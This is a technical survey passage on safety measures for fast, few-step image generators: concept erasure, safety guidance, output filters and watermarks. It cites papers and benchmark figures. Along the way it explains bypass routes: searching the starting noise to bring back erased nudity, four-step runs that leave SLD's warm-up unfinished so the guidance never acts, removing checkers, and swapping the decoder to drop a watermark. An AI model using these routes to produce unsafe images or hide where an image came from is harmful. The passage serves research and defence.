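‖x₀ − x̂‖² = ((1−α)/α) ‖ε − ε̂‖²

At any given noise level, the error in the predicted image is a multiple of the error in the predicted noise, so reducing one reduces the other.

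A consistency model can break this link because its output blends the noisy input x with the estimate x̂, as c_skip·x + c_out·x̂. Suppose a pixel has x₀ = 1, ε = 1, √α = 0.8 and √(1−α) = 0.6, so its noisy value is 1.4. If the model predicts the noise perfectly, x̂ is exactly 1. But with c_skip = 0.1 and c_out = 0.9, the output is 0.14 + 0.9 = 1.04, so the image error is 0.04 even though the noise error is zero. The two errors still agree when c_skip is near 0 and c_out is near 1.

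Measuring the image error directly would avoid the mismatch, but Patel and colleagues found that this also worked poorly. They argue that it ignores what makes a few-step model fast, namely that its guesses about the final image agree from one noise level to the next. Their method, CePU (Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning), uses that agreement as its measure. It adds the same noise to a picture at two neighbouring levels, asks the model for the finished image from each, and takes the squared difference. Let Δ be this difference for the model in training minus the same difference for a frozen copy. The loss is

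−log sigmoid( β(Δ_unsafe − Δ_safe) )

Both Δ values start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training lowers Δ_safe to −0.01 and raises Δ_unsafe to 0.02, the loss falls to 0.05 with β = 100. The model becomes more consistent about the safe picture and less consistent about the unsafe one, even though the prompt asks for the unsafe one in both cases. A second term keeps the model's predictions for the safe prompt close to those of the frozen copy.

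Patel and colleagues make the safe images with the student itself. They add a good deal of noise to an unsafe image, then use the student to denoise it with a harmless prompt, which changes the content but keeps the layout.

CePU's measure is a heuristic. The full image error is the sum of all the small disagreements along the path, and squaring that sum produces cross terms between different steps, which CePU drops. The appendix gives an example where dropping them ranks two models in the wrong order. A trained model has disagreements of 1 and −1, which cancel, so its image error is 0. The frozen copy has disagreements of 0 and 1, so its error is 1. But the squared disagreements sum to 2 for the trained model and 1 for the frozen copy, so CePU's measure ranks the trained model as worse. Patel and colleagues state that they have no general guarantee and rely on experiments.

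CePU was tested on erasing identities from two few-step DreamShaper models, with 64 prompts per celebrity. On version 8, a face classifier recognised Angelina Jolie in 60.9% of images before erasure and none afterwards. The model's accuracy on other celebrities fell from 68.0% to 55.1% with CePU, to 32.8% with the next best preference method and to 26.2% with UCE. Brad Pitt's results were similar. On version 7, CePU left Jolie recognisable in 18.8% of images and Pitt in 7.8%. UCE and ESD removed both completely on that version, but did much more damage to other faces.

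In the nudity tests also run on UCE, ESD and DUO, CePU reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 3,120 to 130 on DreamShaper version 8 (95.8%) and from 876 to 6 on SD-Turbo (99.3%). Images for harmless prompts matched their text almost as well as before. These are the largest reductions among the preference methods, but SafetyDPO, which uses noise-prediction error, came close with 93.0% on DreamShaper and 98.2% on SD-Turbo.

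So the mismatch between noise error and image error can't be a serious obstacle in general. It mainly causes unintended changes to harmless images. On SD-Turbo, SafetyDPO altered these images considerably more than CePU did, with a perceptual distance of 0.137 against 0.079. It is also surprising that CePU does best on SD-Turbo, because that model was made with adversarial distillation and the argument about blended outputs concerns consistency models. Patel and colleagues take the result as a sign that CePU captures something common to few-step models, but it might equally mean that CePU works for reasons other than the one that motivated it.

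Nobody has compared DICE with CePU on the same model and prompts.

### Erasure that depends on the starting noise

An erased model can suppress a concept with one draw of starting noise and produce it with another, even when the prompt is the same. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) named this probabilistic forgetting in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*. They studied it on ordinary many-step models, mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 200 prompts for nudity. They first generated one image per prompt from a fixed seed, the number that determines the starting noise. They then dropped the prompts that had produced nudity and tried 20 other seeds on the rest. For four erasure methods that train the model, nudity appeared in 4% to 25% of the new images.

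In a November follow-up, *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), the same group repeated the single-seed and 20-seed tests on few-step models. They erased nudity from SD-Turbo with five methods, and counted an image as a failure if the OpenNSFW2 detector gave it a probability above 0.5 of being explicit. The last two columns show the same methods with the group's remedy.

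| Method | Fixed seed (of 200) | 20 seeds (of 4,000) | Fixed seed, with remedy | 20 seeds, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 112 (56.0%) | 2,052 (51.3%) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| ESD | 32 (16.0%) | 800 (20.0%) | 31 (15.5%) | 343 (8.6%) |
| AGE | 13 (6.5%) | 374 (9.4%) | 15 (7.5%) | 308 (7.7%) |
| EAP | 12 (6.0%) | 297 (7.4%) | 14 (7.0%) | 168 (4.2%) |
| RECELER | 44 (22.0%) | 675 (16.9%) | 7 (3.5%) | 65 (1.6%) |
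| ACE | 27 (13.5%) | 559 (14.0%) | 21 (10.5%) | 206 (5.2%) |

The two tests give similar failure rates, though the fixed seed gave a worse rate for RECELER. The 20-seed test counts far more failures because it has 20 times as many images. A fixed seed therefore makes the test imprecise more than biased. The larger test shows that the remedy improved both AGE and EAP, but with the fixed seed it seemed to make them worse, because a difference of two failures in 200 images is too small to mean anything. A fixed seed also doesn't show what a user would get by running the same prompt again.

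The remedy changes only the noise used in training. Erasure methods normally draw starting noise at random, so much of their short training goes to noise that would have produced a harmless picture anyway. Komaei Koma and colleagues search for noise that makes the current model draw the concept, then take one erasure step on the resulting picture, using the original method's loss. They repeat the search after each step because the model has changed. The search adjusts the noise by following the gradient of several scoring models, which rate how well the picture fits the prompt and how much people would like it. The search takes about half a second on an A100. With a one-step generator, the gradient passes through the denoiser only once.

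The remedy reduced 20-seed failures on SD-Turbo by between 18% (AGE) and 90% (RECELER), and on SDXL-Turbo, a larger one-step model, by between 12% and 80%. Image quality and prompt matching changed little. Five people also labelled 2,000 SD-Turbo images per method, a rare check on the automatic detectors. They found nudity in 19.3% of images after ordinary ESD and 9.8% with the remedy. For RECELER, the figures were 18.1% and 1.2%. These rates are close to the detector's.

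The benefits were less consistent for other concepts. After ordinary ESD, a classifier still recognised Impressionism in 98% of images generated from prompts that named the style, and the remedy lowered this only to 74%. There was little room to improve on everyday objects, because every method had already reduced recognition to 0.4% or less.

In many-step models, a gradient would have to pass through the whole chain of steps, so *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* uses a method that takes less compute. It draws 20 random noises, scores the resulting pictures with a classifier, and trains on the four most explicit, giving more weight to the worst. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this cut ESD's failures over 20 seeds from 510 to 201 and ACE's from 491 to 60. A smaller version, which draws eight noises and keeps two, did not transfer well to SD-Turbo. It helped ESD and RECELER but left AGE, EAP and ACE with more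 failures than ordinary training. AGE and EAP had only a quarter of their usual training in that comparison, which may explain their results, but ACE had the full amount.

Distillation clearly does not create the dependence on starting noise. Whether it makes the dependence worse is harder to tell, because neither paper compares a student with its own teacher. In the two papers' 20-seed tests, ESD, ACE and RECELER cut failures by 80% to 86% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and by 61% to 73% on SD-Turbo. EAP did better on SD-Turbo, cutting failures by 86%, compared with 66% on version 1.4. SD-Turbo is not a student of version 1.4, so this is only weak evidence that erasure is weaker in the few-step model.

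Even with the remedy, some starting noise makes explicit content more likely. When Komaei Koma and colleagues ran the noise search against finished models, it raised the average explicit-content probability from 0.09 to 0.61 after ordinary ESD, and from 0.08 to 0.26 after ESD with the remedy. An ordinary website user can't choose the starting noise this way, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can.

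### Bounds on what remains

Testing more prompts and seeds finds more failures, so it is hard to know when to stop. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) ran automatic searches on SD-Turbo for prompts that bring back erased sexual content. With 100 queries, the success rate was 0% for ESD, UCE and the training-free method TraSCE. With 10,000 queries, it was 8% for ESD, 65% for UCE and 60% for TraSCE, and the rates were still rising.

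They propose to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate instead. The text encoder turns a prompt that names the concept into a list of numbers, x_c. Mansi and colleagues define a neighbourhood around it, made up of every point within a distance r along directions related to the concept. They then choose a probability distribution over this neighbourhood. The true failure rate p is the chance that a point drawn from it, combined with random starting noise, gives a picture of the concept. From a finite number of samples, the method computes a bound B such that

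Pr(p ≤ B + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is a chosen error margin and 1 − δ the chosen confidence, such as 95%.

If 300 sampled pictures all lacked the concept and the detector never made mistakes, the true rate at which the concept appears would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Detectors do make mistakes, so the method adds an allowance to this bound for errors by two classifiers, one that checks whether a sampled point still represents the concept and one that checks the picture. If the picture classifier could be wrong 5% of the time, no number of samples would bring the bound much below 5%. The guarantee fails if the classifiers make more errors on these pictures than their developers estimated.

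Mansi and colleagues describe the bound as holding uniformly over the neighbourhood, which is easy to misread because the p in their definition is an average. If 1% of the neighbourhood produced nudity every time and the rest never did, p would be 1% and a bound of 2% would be correct, but someone who found that 1% would succeed on every attempt. The bound also doesn't cover prompts outside the neighbourhood or a model that is later fine-tuned.

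They applied the method to six erasure techniques on two generators, for sexual content, artistic styles and celebrities. The certified bounds averaged 16.2% higher than the usual attack success rates, which they interpret as substantial risk that existing tests miss. Part of that gap must come from the allowances for sampling and classifier error, which would raise the bound even for a model that had lost the concept entirely. A low bound would be good evidence that an erasure works on average near the concept's name, but a high one can mean either that the model still produces the concept or that the classifier is unreliable.

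## Safety guidance, negative prompts and outside filters

A developer can steer a generator while it runs, or check its prompts and output images, without changing its weights. Steering depends on the sampler, which has far fewer steps in which to act in a few-step model. Distillation doesn't change the checks on prompts and images, but they have other weaknesses.

### Steering with a second prompt

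A negative prompt n, which names what to leave out, takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

v_guided = v(n) + ω(v(c) − v(n))

Suppose one entry of the velocity is 1.2 for the prompt "a woman on a beach" and 1.3 for the negative prompt "nudity". At ω = 3.5 the sampler uses 1.3 + 3.5 × (1.2 − 1.3) = 0.95, which is further than 1.2 from the nudity prediction. At ω = 1 the two v(n) terms cancel, so the negative prompt has no effect. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a widely available implementation of safety guidance, ignores a negative prompt when guidance is off, according to its documentation. A student run with guidance off therefore produces the same picture whether the negative prompt is "nudity" or blank.

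Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the empty prompt and add a third prediction, for a fixed safety prompt s that lists things like hate, violence, nudity and drug use. Written with velocities, the method (SLD) is

v_guided = v(∅) + ω(v(c) − v(∅) − γ), where γ = μ(v(s) − v(∅))

The factor μ sets how much of the concept direction to subtract, separately for each entry of the latent:

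μ = min(1, S · |v(c) − v(s)|) if v(c) − v(s) < λ, and 0 otherwise

Here S is a safety scale and λ is a threshold. The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but it explains that a larger S sets more entries to 1, which happens only with a minimum.

With v(∅) = 1.0, v(c) = 1.2, v(s) = 1.3, S = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the difference v(c) − v(s) is −0.1, which is below the threshold. The factor μ therefore reaches its cap of 1, γ is 0.3, and the sampler uses 1.0 + 3.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = 0.65 instead of 1.7. If v(s) were 1.1, the difference would be 0.1, which is above the threshold, and the result would stay at 1.7. SLD can thus leave much of a picture unchanged, while a negative prompt affects every entry where the two predictions differ.

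Schramowski and colleagues tested four settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts. They counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold λ | Inappropriate images | FID on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | 18% | Not reported |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
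| SLD, medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompts work less well than SLD, but their figures support this only for SLD's strong and maximum settings. They also estimate that the detectors' false alarm rate is about as high as the 9% in the last row, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly all the truly inappropriate content.

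### A ten-step warm-up in a four-step run

During the warm-up, SLD sets γ to zero so that the image's layout can form before any correction. Schramowski and colleagues chose the warm-up lengths for runs of around 50 steps and advise against a warm-up longer than half the run. Hugging Face's version sets the warm-up as a number of steps rather than as a share of the run, and the default is 10 out of 50.

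In a four-step run, the warm-up for the weak, medium and strong settings therefore never finishes, so the safety guidance never starts. Only the maximum setting, which has no warm-up, would have any effect. A developer using one of the other three settings would disable the protection just by reducing the number of steps to four.

Scaling the warm-up to the length of the run only partly solves the problem. Fifteen, ten and seven steps out of 50 correspond to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.56 steps out of four, which all round to one. If the noise levels are evenly spaced, that one step takes σ from 1 to 0.75. A few-step model sets the layout so early that it could already include a naked figure when the correction begins. Without a warm-up, the correction acts on the layout, which the warm-up was meant to prevent. In a one-step model, the correction can only be applied in the single step or not at all.

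SLD also has a momentum term, which strengthens the correction when it keeps pointing the same way. It adds a multiple of a running average ν to γ, and updates the average after each step:

ν_new = βν + (1 − β)γ

In the strong setting, β is 0.7 and the multiple is 0.5. If the basic correction stays constant, momentum eventually doubles it. Momentum also builds up during the warm-up, so the first correction SLD applies in a 50-step run, at the eighth step, is already 1.68 times the basic one. In a four-step run with no warm-up, the four corrections are 1, 1.15, 1.28 and 1.39 times the basic one.

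### What happens when guidance is forced on a student

Changing the warm-up does not fix the predictions that guidance combines. If the student already has guidance built in, applying the formula exaggerates its prediction a second time. The formula also relies on an empty-prompt prediction that the student was never trained to make.

Unlike a negative prompt, SLD could still correct a student without adding ordinary guidance, because at ω = 1 its formula becomes v(c) − γ. But it would need three predictions per step instead of one. Subtracting γ might also change much besides nudity, because γ is a multiple of the student's concept direction, which Ziv and Sharif found to be badly distorted in SD3.5 Turbo. None of the papers on safety guidance discussed below tests this version.

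In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) forced ordinary guidance on SD3.5 Large Turbo, using four steps and a scale of 2.8. The prompt described a Canadian winter landscape and the negative prompt was "lake". The lake stayed in the picture, and the trees in the background became badly oversaturated. This is a single example, but Guo and Du report more generally that a scale high enough to suppress an unwanted object often ruins the colours.

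Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, explain the damage by looking at the pictures that the two predictions imply. A flow-matching model's estimate of the finished picture is x = z − σv. Guiding the velocity is therefore the same as guiding the estimated pictures:

x_guided = x(n) + ω(x(c) − x(n))

At a scale of 2.8, the formula gives 2.8 times the picture for the prompt minus 1.8 times the picture for the negative prompt. If the two pictures have the same layout and differ only in the lake, the subtraction acts mainly on the lake. Sampling in many small steps helps keep the layouts aligned, because at each step both predictions start from the same partly finished picture. In a student, a single step can produce two quite different pictures, and the formula then exaggerates every difference between them. An entry that is 0.6 in the prompt's picture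 and 0.2 in the negative prompt's picture becomes 1.32, more than twice the larger value.

With very few steps, the result can also contain features of both prompts. Guo and Du cite this finding from Nguyen and colleagues' work on one-step models, and say the result resembles an average of two independently generated pictures. The formula subtracts the second picture, so an inverted trace of it would be more natural than an average. Either would defeat the purpose of a safety prompt, because shapes from the unwanted picture would appear in the final one.

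The timing of a negative prompt also matters. Guo and Du cite a 2024 study by Ban and colleagues in which the model first started to draw the unwanted object and the negative prediction then cancelled it. Applying the negative prompt too early could even cause the object to appear. Ban and colleagues recommend starting it later, which is hard to do in a run of four steps.

### Guidance inside attention

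Two newer methods combine the prompts inside the denoiser rather than at its output. They do this in the attention layers, where each part of the image takes in information from the words of the prompt. The later layers process the combined information and return one prediction, so the sampler doesn't need to subtract one finished picture from another.

Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG) computes the attention output twice, as Z⁺ for the prompt and Z⁻ for the negative prompt. It then takes three steps:

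1. Move away from the negative prompt: Z₁ = Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻).
2. At each position, add up the absolute values in Z₁. If the total is more than τ times the total for Z⁺, shrink Z₁ until it is exactly τ times as large.
3. Mix the result Z₂ with the original: Z = αZ₂ + (1 − α)Z⁺.

For example, suppose Z⁺ is (1, 0.5) and Z⁻ is (0.5, 1), with the standard settings that Guo and Du list (φ = 4, τ = 2.5 and α = 0.125). The first step gives (3, −1.5), whose absolute values add up to three times those of Z⁺. The second step shrinks this to (2.5, −1.25), and the third gives about (1.19, 0.28). The features move away from the negative prompt but stay fairly close to the values that later layers normally receive. An earlier method, NASA, subtracts a multiple of Z⁻ from Z⁺. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that this broke FLUX Schnell's images even at a low strength.

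NAG improved image quality and prompt matching on all six few-step models tested, including FLUX Schnell at four steps, SD3.5 Large Turbo at eight and NitroSD-Realism at one. On Schnell, for example, FID fell from 25.47 to 24.46 and ImageReward, a score trained on human preferences, rose from 1.029 to 1.099. But the negative prompt in all these tests was "Low resolution, blurry", so they measured only whether NAG makes ordinary pictures better. The NAG paper does mention content safety as a use, and it shows pictures from which NAG removed glasses or a tiger.

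Value Sign Flip (VSF), Guo and Du's method, puts the words of both prompts into the same attention calculation and reverses the sign of what the negative words contribute. The result is equivalent to

Z = W Z⁺ − α(1 − W) Z⁻

where W is the share of attention that a part of the image gives to the ordinary prompt. With α = 3.3, a patch of sky that gives 5% of its attention to "lake" gets 0.95 Z⁺ − 0.17 Z⁻. A patch where a lake is forming might give 40%, and gets 0.6 Z⁺ − 1.32 Z⁻. The correction is therefore strongest where the unwanted object is starting to appear, which NAG's fixed φ cannot arrange.

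SD3.5 and FLUX process words and image together, so a reversed word could also disturb the other words. VSF therefore keeps two copies of the negative prompt, one normal and one reversed. Each layer updates the normal copy, and only the image can use the reversed one.

Guo and Du tested the methods on SD3.5 Large Turbo with 200 pairs of prompts, each run with two seeds. The negative prompt usually named an essential part of the object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. They used a multimodal language model to check whether each picture showed the main object without the unwanted part, and to rate the picture's quality.

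| Method | Main object present | Unwanted part missing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 99.0% | 19.5% | 0.968 |
| NAG, standard | 99.3% | 22.0% | 0.968 |
| NAG, stronger | 97.5% | 32.0% | 0.901 |
| NASA | 97.0% | 38.0% | 0.867 |
| VSF, quality setting | 98.0% | 42.0% | 0.986 |
| VSF, strong setting | 87.0% | 54.5% | 0.952 |
| Ordinary guidance, many-step model, 28 steps | 100% | 30.0% | 0.956 |

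VSF on the student removed unwanted parts more often than ordinary guidance did on a many-step model, so negative guidance can work with few steps. On FLUX Schnell, Guo and Du added a step that exaggerates the negative prompt's encoding, and VSF then raised the share of pictures without the unwanted part from 22% to 41%. VSF is also faster than ordinary guidance, which needs a second pass. Eight-step Turbo images took 3.00 seconds with VSF and 2.14 without, and ordinary guidance would have taken about 4.28.

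The judge was only moderately reliable. It agreed with human labels on the unwanted part 85% of the time. It also ranked the quality of VSF's pictures above that of standard NAG's, but people who rated a small sample scored VSF lower (0.823 against 0.895).

A method that leaves the unwanted part in 45% of pictures would be a poor safety measure, though removing the wheels from a bicycle may be harder than putting clothes on a person. A user who asks for exactly what the safety prompt forbids is a more worrying case. Guo and Du tried something similar for artistic effect by putting "car" in both the prompt and the negative prompt, which only partly cancelled the car and left it in the picture in a semi-abstract form. Combining an explicit prompt with the negative prompt "nudity" could well have the same result, but their benchmark does not test this.

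### Recent safety guidance and the models behind it

Researchers have kept improving safety guidance for many-step models. SAFREE removes the parts of the encoded prompt that lie close to a set of unsafe concepts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a controller to SLD or SAFREE. At each step, the controller suppresses unsafe content, protects the harmless parts of the prompt, or leaves the step unchanged. *SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to replace the empty prompt in the guidance formula. The network imitates the empty prompt when the user's prompt is harmless and reverses the guidance when it is harmful.

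Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, train one adapter on safe pictures and another on unsafe ones. They steer away from the unsafe adapter's prediction with a strength that depends on r, the estimated probability density of the current latent under the unsafe model divided by that under the safe one:

strength = αr / (1 + α − αr)

With α = 1, the strength is 0.33 at r = 0.5, 1 at r = 1 and 9 at r = 1.8, and it grows without limit as r approaches 2.

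The table gives some of these methods' main safety results, as the share of images that a detector flagged.

| Method | Model | Prompts | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial | 96.2% → 88.1% |
| SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial | 96.2% → 60.1% |
| Decoupled Safety Control with SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial | 96.2% → 16.7% |
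| SafeCFG | SDXL | Sexual content | 41% → 1% |
| Signed Rectified Flow | SD3.5 Medium | Ring-A-Bell, adversarial | 15.2% → 6.3% |

These methods have safety rates only for models that have not been step-distilled. NAG and VSF have results on few-step models, but no safety rates. The improvement in the last row may amount to only seven images, because its percentages match 12 and 5 images out of 79, the size of the Ring-A-Bell set that *Decoupled Safety Control* uses.

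SafeCFG acts only through guidance, so it should have no effect on a student that runs without external guidance. When Pan and colleagues turned guidance off on Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet flagged 11% of images with or without SafeCFG. The same experiment also supports the suspicion that strong guidance contributes to the high unsafe rates of some students. With ordinary guidance, the flagged share rose to 31% at a scale of 1.5 and 61% at 7.5, on Pan and colleagues' scale where 0 means no guidance.

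The controller in *Decoupled Safety Control* would make only four decisions in a four-step run. Replacing its control over the strength and timing of corrections with SAFREE's default raised the attack success rate from 16.7% to 49.2%, more than replacing any other component. The proof for Signed Rectified Flow shows that almost every continuous path stays out of regions where the unsafe distribution dominates, but a large step could jump across the boundary. Liao and colleagues already limit the strength because it can explode with finite steps.

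SAFREE might transfer best to a distilled student because it acts mostly before the denoiser runs and does not need a second prediction, but this still needs to be tested.

### Distilling a teacher that runs with safety guidance

If a student can learn ordinary guidance from its teacher, it might learn safety guidance the same way. In the SLD example, the teacher's three predictions combine into 0.65, and the student would learn to return 0.65 in one pass. With LADD, the developer would turn on safety guidance while the teacher generates the reference images. The student would then need no extra passes, and users could not remove the protection by deleting a few lines of sampler code.

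The idea seems to be untested for SLD itself, but two experiments come close. Chen, Zhang and Zhou put nudity keywords in the teacher's guidance formula, which cut the student's share of inappropriate images by 22%. Schramowski and colleagues used a negative prompt at generation time, which cut the share by 54%. The distilled version looks weaker, but the comparison is loose because the studies used different keywords and tests.

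Pan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to imitate safety-guided predictions without reducing its number of steps. The share of images that NudeNet flagged fell from 61% to 9%, close to the 4% with SafeCFG itself. Violence fell much less, from 46% to 32%, compared with 14% with SafeCFG. FID also rose from 14.16 to 19.16, while SafeCFG barely changed it. A model can evidently learn part of what safety guidance does, with some loss of image quality, but nobody knows how much it would still learn if the same training also cut it to four steps.

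As with an erased teacher, the distillation set would need to include unsafe prompts. SLD's momentum also complicates distillation because it makes the teacher's correction depend on earlier steps. The same noisy latent can therefore have different targets depending on how the teacher reached it, and a student that receives only the latent has no input that distinguishes these cases. Turning momentum off, or training only on finished pictures, would avoid the problem.

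### Checks on prompts and finished pictures

Distillation doesn't change how a prompt check works, because the check runs before the generator does. But prompt checks were already of limited use. An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from these prompts 39% of the time. Blocking bad words would have missed most of these prompts. A prompt can also be riskier with the student than with the teacher, so a developer who approved prompts by looking at the teacher's images would need to check them again using the student's.

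A filter that checks finished pictures can catch what a prompt filter misses. But SD-Checker's similarity thresholds, one for each concept, date from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Earlier research found that SD-Checker and NudeNet agree with human judgements, but their error rates may differ from one model's pictures to another's. A developer could measure a filter's error rates on the student's pictures by having people label a sample, then counting the filter's misses and false alarms.

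Ziv and Sharif count a NudeNet detection at a confidence of 0.2, while *Decoupled Safety Control* requires a nudity probability above 0.6. Copying a threshold from a paper may therefore produce a much stricter or looser filter than intended.

Even a filter that works equally well on both models lets more unsafe images through per hour when the model is faster. Suppose it catches 90% of the images that NudeNet flags in Ziv and Sharif's test. The share of outputs that are flagged and still get through would be 2.4% for the teacher, down from 24.3% without the filter, and 3.2% for Turbo, down from 32.3%. Someone running explicit prompts for an hour would get about six unsafe images past the filter with the teacher, at about 15 seconds per image, and more than 120 with Turbo, at 0.94 seconds. A service that switches to a few-step model may therefore need to limit how many images each user can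 request, or how many blocked requests it allows.

Filters protect a hosted service much better than a downloadable model. In Hugging Face's software, the image checker is separate from the denoiser and decoder, and whoever runs the program can leave it out. Schramowski and colleagues found in 2022 that the image site lexica.art generated, apparently without any restriction, pictures that Stable Diffusion's checker would have withheld. Safety guidance is just as easy to omit, and it needs maintenance. Hugging Face has deprecated its SLD implementation, which it built for the older Stable Diffusion architecture, and no longer tests it.

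## Watermarks placed in the starting noise or the image decoder

A watermark lets software recognise a posted picture as generated, but it does not stop anyone from making an unsafe picture. Step distillation does not remove marks that the image decoder writes or marks that the provider puts in the starting noise. Software can read a decoder mark directly from the picture, but reading most noise marks requires inversion, which is harder with a few-step model.

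### Marks written by the decoder

Stable Diffusion originally added its watermark in a separate step after generation. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that anyone could disable this step by commenting out one line of code. Their method instead trains the watermark into the decoder's weights.

They first train two networks together. One hides a 48-bit message in an image, and the other, the extractor, recovers the message even after cropping or compression. They then discard the first network, choose a fixed 48-bit signature, and fine-tune the image decoder with the loss

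L = L_message + λ L_image

The first term penalises differences between the signature and the bits the extractor finds in the decoder's picture. The second penalises visible differences from the original decoder's picture. With λ = 2, fine-tuning takes 100 updates on fewer than 500 images, or about a minute on one graphics card. Every picture from that decoder then contains the signature.

To test a picture, the provider runs the extractor and counts how many bits match. A threshold of 41 out of 48 should give about three false alarms in ten million unmarked images. At a false alarm rate of one in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unmodified pictures, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of the image, and 65% of those put through a combination of cropping, colour changes and JPEG compression.

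The fine-tuned decoder adds its signature to whatever latent it receives. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned it on latents of existing images, and the signature still appeared when it decoded generated latents. The signature should therefore also appear when the latents come from a distilled student that uses fewer steps, though this is inferred from how the method works rather than measured on a few-step model.

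Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) improved on this method in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*. They train a network to hide a 64-bit message in the latent instead of the finished picture. They then fine-tune the decoder so that an unmarked latent gives the picture that the original decoder would have made from the marked one. In Stable Signature, the decoder imitates an unmarked picture, and only the loss from the extractor trains it to add the message. The table compares the two losses on the same decoder, from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. All figures except those in the last row are percentages of bits recovered.

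| Change to the picture | Stable Signature's loss | Rebuffi and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Brightness, colour or blur | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Rotation, resizing, cropping or flipping | 91.6 | 93.4 |
| JPEG compression | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Compression, crop and darkening together | 77.7 | 91.3 |
| FID (10.66 without a mark) | 12.09 | 11.48 |

The difference in accuracy in the combined test has a large effect on detection. With 64 bits, a detector must require at least 51 matches (80%) to keep false alarms below one in a million. If bit errors are independent, a mark with 77.7% accuracy passes that threshold in about two pictures out of five, and one with 91.3% accuracy passes almost every time.

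### Replacing the decoder

A decoder watermark disappears if someone replaces the decoder with an unmarked one made for the same latent space. The replacement can still turn the student's latents into pictures, but the extractor will do no better than guessing on them. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the decoder when the developer updates the denoiser often, but not when an unmarked version of the decoder is already public. Step distillation is a large update to the denoiser, so their recommendation applies to a distilled student unless its teacher came with an open, unmarked decoder.

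Few-step models also give people an innocent reason to replace the decoder with a smaller one, which is to save time. If decoding takes 0.1 seconds, it accounts for less than 1% of the time SD3.5 Large needs to make an image, but more than 10% of the time Turbo needs. A small decoder trained on ordinary photographs would not add the watermark, and one trained to imitate the marked decoder may or may not learn to add it. A developer who wants both speed and a watermark should fine-tune the smaller decoder to add the signature before releasing it, although users could still load a different decoder.

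### Three patterns for the starting noise

With a noise watermark, the provider draws starting noise that contains a chosen pattern, generates the picture as usual, and later checks whether the noise that produced a picture has that pattern. The model's weights don't change, so the method suits a hosted service, but someone who downloads the model can avoid the watermark by drawing ordinary noise.

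Tree-Ring, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, places its pattern in the noise's spatial frequencies. Umrajkar and Singh (2025), in *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks*, describe the steps. The provider draws random noise, applies a Fourier transform to one channel, overwrites the values inside a circle with a secret ring-shaped key w, and transforms the result back. To check a picture, the detector estimates the starting noise, applies the Fourier transform again and measures the distance between the values in the circle and the key:

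d = ‖ŵ − w‖

A small distance means the picture is marked. Tree-Ring carries no message, so it can show that a picture came from the service but not which user made it.

Gaussian Shading does carry a message. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, encrypt the message into random-looking bits and use each bit to choose the range from which to draw a noise value. In the simplest version, with one bit per value, the formula is

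z = Φ⁻¹((u + b)/2)

where b is the bit, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a normal distribution. With u = 0.4, a bit of 1 gives Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52 and a bit of 0 gives Φ⁻¹(0.2) = −0.84. A bit of 1 always gives a positive value and a bit of 0 a negative one, so the detector needs only the signs.

Stable Diffusion's usual latent has 16,384 values, so a 256-bit message can be repeated 64 times. The detector takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit. If inversion recovers each sign correctly with 60% probability, independently of the others, the vote still gets about 95% of the bits right.

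Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, object that reusing one Gaussian Shading key gives every picture the same pattern of signs, and they found that pictures made from the same prompt became visibly more alike. Their own method sets each noise value to

z_i = c_i · |y_i|

where y is ordinary random noise and c is a string of +1s and −1s from a pseudorandom code. The provider draws a new string for every picture. Anyone without the key sees random signs, but the key lists small groups of positions whose signs usually multiply to a known result. The detector checks whether more of these relations hold than chance would explain.

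Gunn and colleagues detected their watermark in every undistorted picture from Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, using 50 steps to generate each picture and 50 to invert it. Their code probably depends more on accurate inversion than Gaussian Shading does, because each relation it checks involves three signs in their main experiments. If 90% of signs are correct, the product of three is correct 76% of the time, but if only 60% are correct, that falls to 50.4%, barely better than guessing. A detector can add up thousands of such relations, but each then contributes very little signal. Gunn and colleagues write that using their mark on flow-matching models depends only on finding a suitable way to recover the noise.

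### Steps that are hard to reverse

To reverse a flow-matching step, the detector has to add back the movement that the sampler subtracted:

z = z_new + (σ − σ_new) · v(z)

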